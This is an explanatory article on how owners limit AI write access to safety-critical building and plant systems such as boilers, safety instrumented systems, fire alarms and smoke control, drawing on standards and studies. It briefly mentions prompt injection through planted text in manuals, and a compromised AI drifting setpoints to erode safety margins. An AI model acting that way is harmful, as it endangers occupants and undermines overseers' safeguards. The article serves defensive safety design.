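# Limits on Autonomous AI Control of Safety-Critical Building and Industrial Systems

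## How buildings and plants are controlled, and what write access means

Computers run most of the equipment that keeps large buildings habitable and industrial plants working. They open valves, start pumps, change fan speeds and hold temperatures and pressures steady. Engineers call these computers operational technology (OT), which includes factory control, building management and fire control systems. Some of the equipment is safety-critical, meaning that a wrong or missing command can burn, poison or suffocate people.

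Owners now use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work, mainly because they hope to save energy and avoid breakdowns. Some AI systems only read measurements, and others advise the staff. Some also have write access, the technical ability to change a value, mode or program in a controller. Limits on autonomous AI control determine which of those changes an AI system can make without a person's approval and which it cannot make at all. These limits are based on a practice much older than AI, keeping the equipment that protects people separate from the equipment that does the everyday work. An ordinary heating boiler contains both kinds of equipment.

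### A control loop, with and without AI

In a hot-water boiler, a sensor measures the water temperature. A controller compares the reading with a target value, the setpoint, and turns the burner up, down or off. The sensor then measures the new temperature, and the cycle repeats. In a typical boiler, according to the trade magazine Plumbing & Mechanical, the burner drops to a low flame at 175°F and the operating control has a setpoint of 180°F (82°C). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same loop for refineries, pipelines and power stations, where the controller operates valves, breakers, switches and motors instead of a burner.

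The loop works the same way wherever the setpoint comes from. An operator may type it at a screen, or a schedule may lower it at night. Often a second, slower loop calculates it. NIST notes that such nested loops run on cycles from milliseconds to minutes. An AI system that writes setpoints replaces the operator, the schedule or the slower loop, and leaves the fast loop unchanged.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes replacing fixed control rules with a learned program at two chilled-water plants, which cool water and pump it around buildings to absorb heat. The fixed rules, called a "sequence of operations", normally determine when each chiller runs and what water temperature it aims for. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, let the program control the plants on alternate days. Every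 five minutes, it took in about 50 measurements and returned 12 values, which were either setpoints or commands to turn equipment on or off. A chiller given a setpoint of 42°F still used its own internal control to aim for that temperature.

The learned program differed from the fixed rules in the range of commands it could send. Many settings had never varied in the historical data because the fixed rules always produced the same values. The learned program scored about 100,000 candidate combinations of settings at each step and could pick one that the plant had never run. The building management system (BMS) is the network of controllers that runs a building's heating, cooling, ventilation and often lighting. It kept its own safety checks and could alter a command before the equipment received it.

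### Ordinary control and protection

A boiler has a separate safety device, the high-limit control, in case its operating control fails. The National Board's *Operating Controls*, a guide for boiler inspectors, explains that this device never acts in normal conditions but must stop the burner if the operating control fails and the water overheats. In the guide's example, it trips at 210°F, far enough above the operating setpoint that a trip is good evidence of a fault. Many high-limit controls then stay tripped until somebody resets them by hand, which brings a person to the boiler room to look for the cause.

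Stopping the burner at 210°F is a safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specified dangerous condition arises. In a safe state, the equipment no longer poses a danger. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Control of power boilers*, the interlocks on power boilers must shut the equipment down on loss of flame, low water or abnormal furnace pressure, whether the main control is in automatic or manual. By the same logic, it should not matter whether an AI is issuing the commands. However, the National Board warns that a jumper wire across a control's terminals can bypass the control, which is legitimate during testing but dangerous if someone leaves the wire in place to keep a faulty boiler running. A software command that disables a limit has the same effect.

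Whole buildings have a similar division. The BMS manages comfort and energy use, while the fire alarm panel is a life-safety system, which protects occupants in an emergency. Bushby's *Integrating Fire Alarm Systems with Building Automation and Control Systems* (2001) explains how designers kept the two apart with a gateway that let other building systems get information from the fire alarm system and shielded it from interference. The panel had relays that could override the normal controls of fans and dampers to manage smoke, and only authorised staff were to silence or reset an alarm. Beckhoff's *Integrating fire alarm systems into building management systems* (2025), a supplier's account of a newer gateway, still describes fire alarm systems as independent of building automation.

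Bushby also saw why fire systems and building controls would become harder to separate. Ventilation that varies the airflow to each room was too complicated for a fire panel's relays to control. Under the proposed solution, the panel would switch the ventilation controllers into a smoke-control mode and leave the details to them. In a building designed this way, the BMS performs part of a safety function, and an AI with write access to the fans can send commands to equipment needed for smoke control.

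Industrial plants have a basic process control system (BPCS), which keeps the process running, and a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) with its own sensors, logic and valves. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) gives the example of a pressure vessel, where pressure sensors feed a programmable safety controller that operates a shutdown valve under a simple if-then rule. The separation is meant to keep a BPCS failure from disabling the SIS. NIST records that engineers used to keep the SIS physically separate, with no connection to the rest of the control system, and that some modern products combine the two so that the SIS can pass information to the BPCS. Combined products must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, but they create a communication path that the older design did not have.

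### When "off" is safe and when it is not

Equipment is fail-safe if a fault, such as a lost signal or a power cut, drives it to its safe state. A typical gas valve needs electricity to stay open, and a spring closes it when the current stops. Fail-operational equipment keeps working after a fault, perhaps with less capacity. NIST's guide does not use that term, but it notes that where the failure of a control function would have severe effects, the system often has to keep operating through redundant controls or in a degraded state.

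The right design for a piece of equipment depends on its safe state, which may be off, open, closed or running. A smoke-extraction fan has to run during a fire. Shutting down a boiler is not always safe either. Weil-McLain's *CSD-1 Control Supplement*, a manufacturer's manual, warns that badly mounted water-level controls can cause needless shutdowns and lock the boiler out, and that the resulting loss of heat can lead to substantial freeze damage.

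Suppose an AI writes 215°F to the operating control of the boiler described above. When the water heats past 210°F, the high-limit control trips and the burner stops, so nobody in the boiler room gets hurt. The National Board suggests raising the operating control above the limit as one way to test the limit. This kind of protective device caps the harm a bad command can do, but the shutdown can still lead to damage. If the limit needs a manual reset and the building is empty over a cold weekend, the pipes may freeze.

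### Where the AI sits

The Purdue model sorts a plant's computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. Level 0 holds sensors and actuators. Level 1 holds local controllers such as the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs a fixed program in a loop to read sensors and drive equipment. Level 2 holds operator screens and supervisory systems for a single line or process, and level 3 holds site-wide systems, including the archive of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the lead cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, and seven partner agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. Some newer PLCs also run small pre-trained models at level 1, for tasks such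 as detecting anomalies.

The level at which an AI system runs is a poor guide to what it can change, which matters more. The program that Luo and colleagues tested ran outside the BMS, and it still turned chillers on and off. The forms of access fall into a rough order.

### A ladder of access

| Form of access | In a building | In an industrial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | A fault detector receives chilled-water temperatures | A maintenance model receives a generator's sensor history |
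| Advise a person | A program suggests a warmer supply-air setpoint, and the operator enters it | A model recommends a date for a repair, and the maintenance planner approves it |
| Write a setpoint within bounds | An AI moves the chilled-water temperature between a fixed minimum and maximum | An AI moves the oxygen target in a wastewater tank between a fixed minimum and maximum |
| Write modes, or start and stop equipment | An AI starts a second chiller | An AI starts a standby pump or switches a controller from automatic to manual |
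| Change controller logic | An AI rewrites the sequence of operations | An AI loads a new program into a PLC |
| Write to a safety function | An AI resets a fire alarm or raises a boiler's high limit | An AI raises the pressure at which the SIS closes a shutdown valve |

Each increase in access removes a safeguard against the AI's mistakes. With read access alone, a wrong prediction wastes money. In an example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, a model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead might lead the owner to replace parts too early. If the AI only gives advice, a person decides whether to act on it, although the agencies caution that staff who rely on it may overlook the same problems as the model and lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Once the AI writes setpoints, the bounds on those setpoints and the control loop below limit the effect of its mistakes. An AI that can change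 controller logic can delete those bounds if they are part of the same program. Partly for this reason, NIST advises plants to leave the physical key on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during active programming. At the level above that, the AI can alter the device that would have caught its errors.

Permission to change a setpoint can include permission to turn equipment off. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a controller, designed for an Australian university, that selects the water flow through each chiller, with zero flow meaning the chiller is off. Permission to write a flow setpoint whose range includes zero is therefore also permission to stop the chiller, even if the configuration file labels it only as a setpoint.

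Other schemes classify systems by who makes the decisions. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). It distinguishes models that advise, models whose output a person reviews, models that act alone in low-risk matters such as comfort setpoints, and models that act alone where safety is at stake, such as in equipment sequencing, emergency ventilation and emergency boiler shutdown. Four of the studies let a model act alone in low-risk matters, and none let one act alone where safety was at stake. The review stops at March 2026 and excludes preprints and vendors' products, so someone may have tried this outside the studies it covers.

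### Why learned controllers are harder to verify

An engineer can read a fixed program rule by rule, trace each rule to a written requirement and test it on both sides of every threshold. The same inputs will still produce the same outputs next year. CISA and ASD's ACSC count such PLC logic as AI in the broadest sense, but their guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, where the safety questions are more complex.

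Predictive models learn from past data, rather than from written rules, to estimate a quantity such as tomorrow's cooling load or the date of a bearing failure. Myklebust and colleagues point out that the specification enters only indirectly, through training data that may be incomplete, and that the finished model is hard to explain. Its accuracy can also fall as conditions move away from those in the training data. Ordinary test scores may not reveal serious defects. Luo and colleagues found that their models often predicted energy use well without using the control settings, because the old control rules had hardly varied them, and this made those models useless for choosing settings. The team found the defect by raising and lowering a chiller setpoint by half a degree and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected.

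Reinforcement learning controllers go further and choose actions, learning by trial and error from a numerical reward such as lower energy use. *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers* (2025) explains that developers typically train them in a simulator, because experiments on a real plant are risky and costly. Test results are then only as reliable as the simulator's modelling of bad conditions, such as too little cooling water flowing on a day of heavy demand. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so their controller learned from the live plants. They retrained its model every day, which meant that the model running the plants changed slightly from one day to the next.

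A controller can guarantee that it will meet some safety limits, but can only predict whether it will meet others. Luo and colleagues had 59 constraints on the commands themselves, which the program could guarantee by discarding any command that broke one. Another 24 applied to measured results in the plant, which depend on physics as well as on the command. The program could only forecast those results, and Luo and colleagues judged a hard guarantee impossible. The fixed rules sometimes broke these 24 constraints too, partly because people had set some of the limits too tightly. The Australian design instead gives the controller a large negative reward until it satisfies its hard constraints. This penalty makes violations rare if training goes well, but it does not block a forbidden command in an unfamiliar situation.

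Language-model agents take instructions in plain language and act through software tools. Neubauer and colleagues cite one workflow whose recommendations changed from run to run, and a fault-finding model that labelled faults almost perfectly but reasoned unreliably about their causes. Providers may update a model without notice, and earlier test results then no longer apply to it. Agents also read manuals and work orders, where an attacker can plant text that steers them (prompt injection). GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the most common models in the 66 studies reviewed. Both are well behind today's models, so the error rates are probably out of date. Only four of the studies got as far as a pilot, so field tests are still lacking even if newer models perform better.

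The agents in the review were also too slow for the faster ventilation loops, needing seconds to minutes per cycle. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, therefore treat the language model as a slow supervisor that adjusts the targets of a fast, certified controller, and examine what can be proved about the two together. They write the model's output as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal target and δ is the error, including anything the model has made up. If the fast controller responds smoothly to its target, the disturbance to the physical command is at most L × |δ|, where L is a constant of that controller. A suitably stable loop can absorb a disturbance of limited size.

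Nobody knows how large δ can get. Du and Chan assume only that errors above a given size have a limited probability, and they allow for rare, very large ones. They present their argument as a template for designers and call the general lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem. A fixed minimum and maximum on the target, enforced outside the model, would limit the error without assuming anything about how the model behaves.

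## Deciding which systems an AI may not write to

A fixed minimum and maximum work for a chilled-water setpoint because a building can tolerate every value between them. Some points (single values, modes or programs that software can change in a controller) have no such range. A boiler's high limit has one correct setting, and nobody should let an AI reset a fire alarm during a fire. Owners therefore need a way to decide which points an AI may not write to at all.

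Five questions settle most cases:

1. Is the point part of a safety function?
2. Can a wrong value cause harm before anyone or anything can respond?
3. Can staff undo the effect?
4. If the AI is wrong, does an independent protection layer remain, meaning a safeguard that works even if the control system and the other safeguards have failed?
5. Does the point share hardware with a safety function?

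This test combines long-standing practice in safety engineering with newer guidance on AI agents, and no single published rule contains it. It depends on a hazard analysis of the particular site, because the same type of valve can be harmless in one plant and critical in another.

### What the questions cover

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a control system as safety-related if it significantly reduces the risk of a hazard, or if it has to work for the equipment to reach or stay in a safe state. That covers everything the function needs, including the power supply and the compressed air that moves the valves. IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2017), an international standard, likewise defines a safety instrumented system to include every device from the sensor to the final element, the valve or switch that acts on the process. An AI that can recalibrate a pressure sensor can therefore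 defeat a trip without changing its logic.

Under HSE's guidance, a continuously operating controller counts as safety-related, however it is labelled, once the owner relies on it to fail less than 10⁻⁵ times an hour (about once in 11 years) to show that the risk is tolerable. An owner who argues that a plant is safe because its AI controller hardly ever fails therefore has to treat that controller as a safety system and prove its reliability accordingly.

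Engineers call the time available for a response the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. Noticing the problem, deciding what to do and moving the equipment must all fit within that period. Suppose an AI closes the cooling valve on a vessel, which will then overheat in 15 minutes unless someone responds. An alarm sounds after 5 minutes, the operator takes 8 minutes to find the cause, and the reopened valve needs another 4 minutes to bring the temperature under control. The full response takes 17 minutes, so the vessel overheats before it is complete.

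Operators can make mistakes even when they have enough time to respond. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. CISA and ASD's ACSC, in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

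The reversibility criterion comes mainly from guidance on software agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, lists it among the factors that determine how much damage an agent can do. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of IT support request on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. In a physical plant, the effect of a command must be reversible as well as the command itself, because an operator who restores a setpoint in seconds still cannot recover gas that has already been released.

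Industrial plants have several layers of safeguards. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, lists ordinary control, then alarms that call an operator, then automatic trips and relief valves. Each layer should act only if the previous one has failed. To check a control point that an AI might write to, an engineer can assume that the AI sends the worst value the controller will accept and leaves it there, and then name the device that prevents the harm. An alarm from the same controller does not count, and neither does a limit that the AI can edit. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) gives the underlying principle that a control function should not be its own final protection layer, which process safety engineers adopted long before AI.

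Shared hardware can connect a harmless-looking point to a safety function. PTQ takes the strict view that a safety instrumented system must share no sensors, logic or final elements with the basic process control system. HSE allows some sharing if the designer defines how the systems stay independent and accounts for single faults that could disable both. The systems may share a power supply, a cable route or a maintenance procedure as well as a valve. An AI that makes frequent small adjustments could wear out a shared valve that has to close in an emergency.

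### Three classes of points

A point belongs in the never-writable class if it is part of a safety function, or if it shares hardware with one and writing to it could let the AI block or delay that function. It also belongs there if a wrong value could do serious harm and no independent layer would act in time. An alarm that relies on a person to respond is rarely an adequate layer when the harm is irreversible.

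An AI may write to most everyday controls, but only within bounds that separate software or hardware enforces. A wrong value wastes energy, makes people uncomfortable or damages equipment, and the bounds limit the loss. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes this arrangement for a language-model agent at an industrial dry-room plant, which supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Every command passes through fixed code that checks whether the point is on the permitted list, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently written to the plant. The code also limits the size of each step and the total change per hour and over time, and imposes a wait between changes.

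An AI may write freely to a point only if every value the device accepts is harmless and easy to reverse. Few points in an industrial plant qualify. A point should stay off limits until all five questions about it have answers.

| Class | System or point | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never writable | Fire alarm reset, smoke-control mode | Part of a life-safety system |
| Never writable | Boiler high limit, flame safeguard | Stops the burner when ordinary control fails |
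| Never writable | SIS logic, trip settings and bypasses | The AI could disable the device that catches its errors |
| Never writable | Emergency cooling of a reactor | Has to keep running to hold the safe state |
| Never writable | Isolation-room pressure and airflow | Infection is irreversible, and only an alarm stands behind the control |
| Within bounds | Chilled-water and supply-air temperature | Effects are slow, and the equipment keeps its own limits |
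| Within bounds | Data-centre cooling setpoints | Servers protect themselves, but an outage is costly |
| Within bounds | Oxygen target in a wastewater tank | Staff normally have time to correct it |
| Within bounds, with conditions | Chlorine dose | Needs an independent device that can stop the water |
| Within bounds, with conditions | Everyday speed of a smoke-control fan | The fire command must always prevail |
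| Freely writable | Decorative lighting | No setting is harmful |
| Freely writable | Batch name on a production display | Changes no equipment |

The table gives typical classifications, but a hazard analysis can change how a point is classified. Supply-air temperature may be a matter of comfort in an office but critical in a laboratory that stores unstable chemicals.

### Hard cases

A hospital isolation room for airborne infections draws air in from the corridor, so the exhaust has to remove slightly more air than the supply delivers. An AI that reduces the exhaust to save energy can reverse the flow without anyone in the corridor noticing. A pressure monitor may raise an alarm, but a nurse or engineer still has to respond correctly, and restoring the airflow does not undo any exposure that has already happened. The AI should therefore have no write access to the pressure difference or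 to either airflow. Rooms for patients with weak immune systems need higher pressure than the corridor, so a rule that more exhaust is always safer would fail there. The AI could still adjust the room temperature within bounds if a heating coil controls it without changing the airflow.

It is less clear whether an AI should be allowed to control data-centre cooling. Overheated servers seldom injure anyone directly, and they slow down or switch themselves off before they are badly damaged. That protection is independent of the cooling controls, but it protects only the hardware. If the servers handle emergency calls, the shutdown itself is harmful. The cooling system's safe state is running, so an AI should not be able to stop the last few units. A reasonable arrangement lets the AI adjust temperatures and fan speeds within bounds, sets a minimum number of running units, and lets each unit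 restart under local control if the AI stops communicating. It gives the AI no control over fire suppression or the emergency power switch.

At a drinking-water plant, too little chlorine leaves germs alive and too much can make people ill, so stopping the dosing pump protects against only one of the two errors. The treated water may also be on its way to homes before a laboratory result arrives. An AI can adjust the dose safely if a separate analyser measures the chlorine after treatment and can automatically close a valve to stop the water when the reading is too high or too low. The valve must also close before water passing the analyser can reach the first customer. Without such a device, the dose belongs in the never-writable class. The leak detectors and shut-off valves on a chlorine gas supply always belong there.

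Bushby's smoke-control mode depends on using the same fan for ventilation and for clearing smoke. If the owner applied PTQ's rule for industrial plants, the AI could not write to that fan at all, and the owner would probably lose much of the energy saving that justified installing the AI.

The owner can instead treat the fan as several control points. The AI may change the everyday speed within bounds, but not the smoke-control mode, the controller's program or the setting that determines which commands take priority. Engineers can test this division by repeatedly sending stop commands through the AI's interface while the fire panel is commanding the fan to run. If the fan stops or starts late, the AI should not have access to it. The dampers on the same duct need the same test, because the fan can't clear smoke through a closed damper. Fire codes may impose stricter limits.

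An AI that only ranks or suppresses alarms can disable a safety function, even though it never moves a valve. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains that some functions consist of a sensor, an alarm, a person and the equipment that person operates. If the AI hides the alarm, the operator gets no warning from the sensor and the function fails. HSE classes such a function as a safety instrumented system (SIS), with the operator as one of its parts, if it reduces the risk of a major accident by a factor of more than ten.

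HSE's guidance on control systems also endorses the advice that safety-related alarms should have the highest priority, look different from other alarms and stay visible while they are active. An AI that moves one of these alarms down a list goes against this advice, even if it deletes nothing. It could have more freedom with general alarms about product quality or equipment reliability. During a major upset, operators may face more alarms than they can read, and HSE accepts established ways of reducing the number, such as hiding a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm sounds. HSE also wants controls that restore a hidden alarm when it becomes relevant again. An AI could group and rank general alarms under the same condition, provided that a fixed rule, rather than the AI, restores them.

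A coding agent on an engineering workstation fits the five questions worst, because it has no single point to assess. Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026) announces an agent that writes PLC code and operator screens inside the company's engineering software, reads electrical design files, and adds devices to the project. Many such workstations can load programs into controllers, so an agent running with an engineer's permissions may be able to reach everything the engineer can.

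The sensible approach is to classify an agent by the most dangerous system its workstation can write to. If the workstation can write to a safety controller, the agent should work on a copy of the project. An engineer can then review the changes and load them from a machine the agent cannot use. Owners may also need to look for agents they never approved. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* points out that AI tools may already be running on devices with authorised access to control systems, even at plants that have not formally deployed any.

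### The debate over where the line belongs

Some engineers would keep AI out of certified control loops entirely, which removes the need to predict what it will do there. Foster (2026), in *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race*, calls this the most effective guardrail at the level of system design, and would leave PLCs and hardwired interlocks to enforce tested behaviour. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* argues the same for mobile robots. AI can choose a 3,000-pound vehicle's route, but a separate system with verifiable logic has to stop the vehicle before it hits a worker. CISA and ASD's ACSC also oppose using language models for safety decisions in OT.

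A ban can also leave a worse controller in place. If the present safeguard is an operator who misses one alarm in ten, keeping AI out preserves that failure rate. Fixed logic also protects only against hazards that someone anticipated. In 2018, a robot at a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent while working as designed, according to EHS Today. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. EHS Today recommends a better risk assessment at each site, which would help, but fixed logic would still miss any hazard the assessment missed. Neither Foster nor EHS Today compares accident rates with and without AI, so their arguments don't show how much harm a ban prevents or causes.

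Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, would not let AI alter the protection layers. It could not change shutdown logic or trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. It could advise, optimise and coordinate if its authority is bounded and monitored and a person can override it. In his view, risk depends on what an AI has the authority to change, not only on its capability, so a very capable model that only gives advice may be less dangerous than a mediocre one that writes setpoints. Neubauer and colleagues are stricter about language models in heating and ventilation. For closed-loop control, they recommend that the models only advise, with hard-coded limits outside the model and a fallback controller, a simple program that takes over when the AI fails.

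An independent safety layer sometimes fails, so an AI that makes it act more often can increase the risk of an accident. Suppose a shutdown system fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If ordinary control lets the process reach the trip point once in 10 years, an accident follows about once in 1,000 years. An AI that saves energy by running closer to the limit, and trips the system once a year, raises the accident rate to once in 100 years without touching any protective device. HSE therefore expects designers to consider how failures of ordinary control add to the demands on safety systems. By the same arithmetic, an AI that causes fewer trips than the controller it replaces makes accidents less likely. Owners can find out whether an AI has increased or reduced these demands by counting trips and near-trips before and after they install it.

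Others want AI to be part of the safety function. *Autonomy Demands Safety* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that AI is driving changes in safety systems as people and machines interact in more varied ways. The argument is strongest where existing devices detect very little. A light curtain stops a machine when something breaks its beam, but a camera with a trained model might recognise a person climbing in from the side. A gas detector responds only to gas that reaches it. If an AI can detect the danger earlier, refusing to use it means more injuries.

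Proving that the AI detects hazards reliably is much harder. *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a 2025 position paper from the International Society of Automation, describes machine-learning systems as lacking a well-established assurance regime and clear standards. The functional safety standards require evidence that is hard to produce for such systems. A compromise is to let the AI trigger a shutdown but never prevent one, so that the existing device still works when the AI misses something. However, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI can cause needless downtime and distract operators into further mistakes. Where safety depends on equipment continuing to run, as with emergency cooling, a false shutdown is itself dangerous.

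For ordinary control, Koelemij's position is stronger. It denies the AI any means of disabling protection, and owners can measure the main remaining risk, which is extra demand on the safety systems. Inside safety functions, the case for AI is good only where it adds a detector and leaves the existing one alone. Replacing a certified device with AI would require evidence of reliability, and ISA's account suggests the industry does not yet know how to produce that evidence.

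### Excluding by name, by consequence or by list

The simplest exclusion is a list of systems the AI may not write to, such as the fire alarm, the safety instrumented system and the burner controls. A purchasing contract can include such a list, and an auditor can check it. However, dangerous control points are often part of systems that aren't classed as safety systems. The fan that clears smoke belongs to the building management system, the compressed air for a shutdown valve to the plant's utilities, and alarm ranking to the operator's display. An exclusion that covers only "safety systems" would still let the AI write to all three.

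Owners can instead exclude any change that could injure someone or do irreversible damage, whatever the system is called. This rule would cover the fan, the compressed air and the alarms, provided that someone foresees the consequence, which nobody did with the bear repellent. Koelemij also describes changes that are acceptable one at a time but unsafe together, such as a slow drift in setpoints combined with postponed maintenance and altered alarm priorities. An attacker who has compromised the AI could use such a sequence to reduce the plant's safety margin without causing an immediate trip. Like the rule, the five questions can miss these combinations because they examine one point at a time. A hazard analysis has to consider combinations separately, starting with points that affect the same vessel, room or air duct.

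An allowlist names the only points that the AI may write to, and the system rejects writes to any others. Unlike the other two methods, this puts forgotten and newly installed equipment off limits by default. But a list of addresses and ranges does not model the physical process. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs a coating machine within enforced limits. Those limits include no model of how the coating forms, so the team has to judge the finished mirrors separately. A command can pass every check and still ruin the product, which at a waterworks is drinking water. Caps on cumulative change, like those at the dry-room plant, slow a harmful drift but cannot detect a bad combination of settings.

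Allowlists also go out of date. If a contractor connects a listed output to a different pump, the AI's permission passes to that pump and nothing in the software looks wrong. Whoever approves changes to the plant therefore has to review the list as part of each change.

The three methods work better together than alone. An analysis of consequences determines which points go on the allowlist, the allowlist blocks writes to all other points, and a short list of named exclusions guards against mistakes in the analysis. Owners cannot drop the named exclusions even if they trust their analysis, because building codes regulate fire alarms, lifts and burners as named systems.

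## Fire, smoke, lift, door and burner controls in buildings

Long before anyone connected an AI to a building, building codes and product standards specified which devices and people may start, stop or override life-safety equipment in an emergency. Most never mention AI, and they seldom need to, because an AI is not among the devices and people they allow.

The examples here are mostly American. The International Building Code (IBC) and the standards of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) are model texts that become law when a state or city adopts them, so neighbouring towns may enforce different editions. NFPA 72, the fire alarm code, has a chapter on emergency control functions, which are actions the fire alarm starts in other equipment. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, lists fan control, smoke dampers, lift recall and the release of door holders as examples, and notes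 that the term refers to the functions rather than the equipment that performs them. An AI can therefore be allowed to control a fan in normal operation but not once the fire alarm sounds.

### Fire alarms

A fire alarm panel takes signals from smoke detectors, sprinkler flow switches and manual call points, sounds the alarm and starts the emergency functions. Authorised staff and firefighters can silence the alarm and reset the panel. Software could leave people inside a burning building by wrongly silencing the alarm, or by setting it off needlessly so often that they learn to ignore it.

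UL 864 is the US product standard for these panels and their accessories. A test laboratory "lists" a product that meets it, and the listing can depend on the installer turning some features off. Siemens' *Compliance Notice for ULC Norms* sets out those restrictions for Desigo CC, software that staff use to supervise a whole building. Fire control is allowed only at a staffed station. Phone apps and the link to Siemens' cloud platform may display fire data but not send commands, so an AI on the cloud platform could monitor the fire system but not silence its alarms. A listed system must not include the scripting or energy management modules, and alarm suppression must be off.

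Fire panels also differ from industrial safety systems. In Control Global's *The philosophy of fire alarms and safety* (2024), the safety engineer Simon Lucchini points to fire panels' longer battery backup, standard displays that any fire crew can read, and certified designers and installers. A controller certified for industrial safety may still need separate approval before it can be used as a fire panel.

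Many owners want fire data on the BMS. MSA Safety's *Fire Alarm Control Panels* describes a gateway that passes alarms, faults and battery warnings to it. Because the gateway has no UL 864 approval, the company allows its data to be used only for information, not to start an alarm or fire suppression. This rule restricts how the data is used but does not make the connection one-way, and the gateway sends data requests to some panels. An owner who connects an AI on the BMS side should find out which messages the panel will accept.

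Hart (2021), in *Determining the extent of fire alarm acceptance testing*, explains the NFPA 72 rule for changes to site-specific software, the programming that links each detector in a building to a response. After a change, technicians must test every function they know it affects, plus 10% of the other initiating devices (such as detectors and call points), up to 50. The extra tests are required because a small edit can unintentionally alter other responses. In Hart's example, someone adds three detectors to a panel with 50 devices. This requires 5 extra tests if the panel works alone, but 50 if its alarms also trigger functions across a network of more than 1,000 devices. Programs that compare the old and new software can help find unintended changes, but they do not replace the tests.

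Cunningham Security's *When Must a Commercial Fire Alarm Be Retested After Repairs or Upgrades?* (2026), a fire alarm contractor's guide, describes a separate rule for updates to the panel's underlying program. An update typically calls for a functional test of 10% of the system, including at least one device on every input and output circuit. If someone makes the update remotely, a qualified person must still be in the building to test it.

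These rules make a self-updating AI impractical inside a fire panel. Luo and colleagues retrained their chiller model every day, and a fire panel that changed as often would need technicians to test it every day. An AI that runs only in the BMS avoids this, and may not be tested at all, because the fire alarm's software hasn't changed.

### Smoke control

A smoke-control system uses fans and dampers (movable plates that open or close a duct) to keep smoke out of stairs and away from people still leaving. A common method is to extract air from the burning floor and blow air into the floors above and below, so that air leaks towards the fire.

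IBC section 909 contains the main US rules. *The proposed amendments to the 2024 IBC to Chapter 9* (Baiamonte) reproduces the 2024 text and proposes changes for Georgia. The control unit needs a UL 864 listing as smoke-control equipment. Automatic sequences start from the sprinkler system, from manual controls for the fire department, or from smoke detectors that the engineering analysis calls for; an AI's prediction is not a listed trigger. NFPA 92, the design standard for smoke control, also requires the UL 864 listing, and NFPA (2023) explains that the listing laboratory checks how the equipment ranks competing signals.

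Firefighters get their own panel, with an on-auto-off switch for each fan and an open-auto-close switch for each damper. Under the 2024 text, a command from this panel has priority over every other control point in the building. Other controls can operate a fan or damper only while its switch is set to auto. The panel can also override devices that protect equipment, such as freeze and high-temperature cutouts, but not the power disconnects that the electrical code requires. Massachusetts state regulations set the same priority.

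*System Design Parameters*, an older design manual, specifies the lower priority levels. Automatic smoke control overrides the ordinary ventilation program and any manual command from a terminal other than the firefighters' panel. An AI that sends commands through the BMS shares the lowest priority with the ordinary program.

In Control Global, the consultant Béla Lipták proposes an automatic layer that would assess the consequences of each command and overrule dangerous ones, whether they came from a person or a machine. He cites Chernobyl, where operators had turned off automatic safety controls. In a building fire, such a layer would need the information firefighters have, for example that one stair is full of smoke and people are using the other. Sensors may not detect that, so giving firefighters priority, as the codes do, seems right here.

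A wrong command can do harm in either direction. If the fans blow too weakly, smoke enters the stairs, and if they blow too hard, people cannot open the doors. Engineers calculate the force needed to start a hinged door moving as

F = F_dc + (K × W × A × ΔP) / (2 × (W − d))

where F_dc is the force that overcomes the door closer, W is the door's width, A its area, d the distance from the handle to the latch edge and ΔP the pressure difference. K is 5.2 in US units. Take a door 3 feet wide and 7 feet high, with its handle 3 inches from the edge. At 0.35 inches of water, the most the IBC allows in one type of pressurised stair, the air adds about 21 pounds to the force. At 1 inch it adds about 60 pounds, and many people could not open the door. The code's usual limit is 30 pounds, including the closer.

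The order of commands matters too. Rimkus' *How Smoke Control Systems Protect Buildings*, from an engineering consultancy, warns that a fan starting before its dampers open can damage ducts and put enough force on doors to trap people. An AI that closed a damper during start-up could have the same effect.

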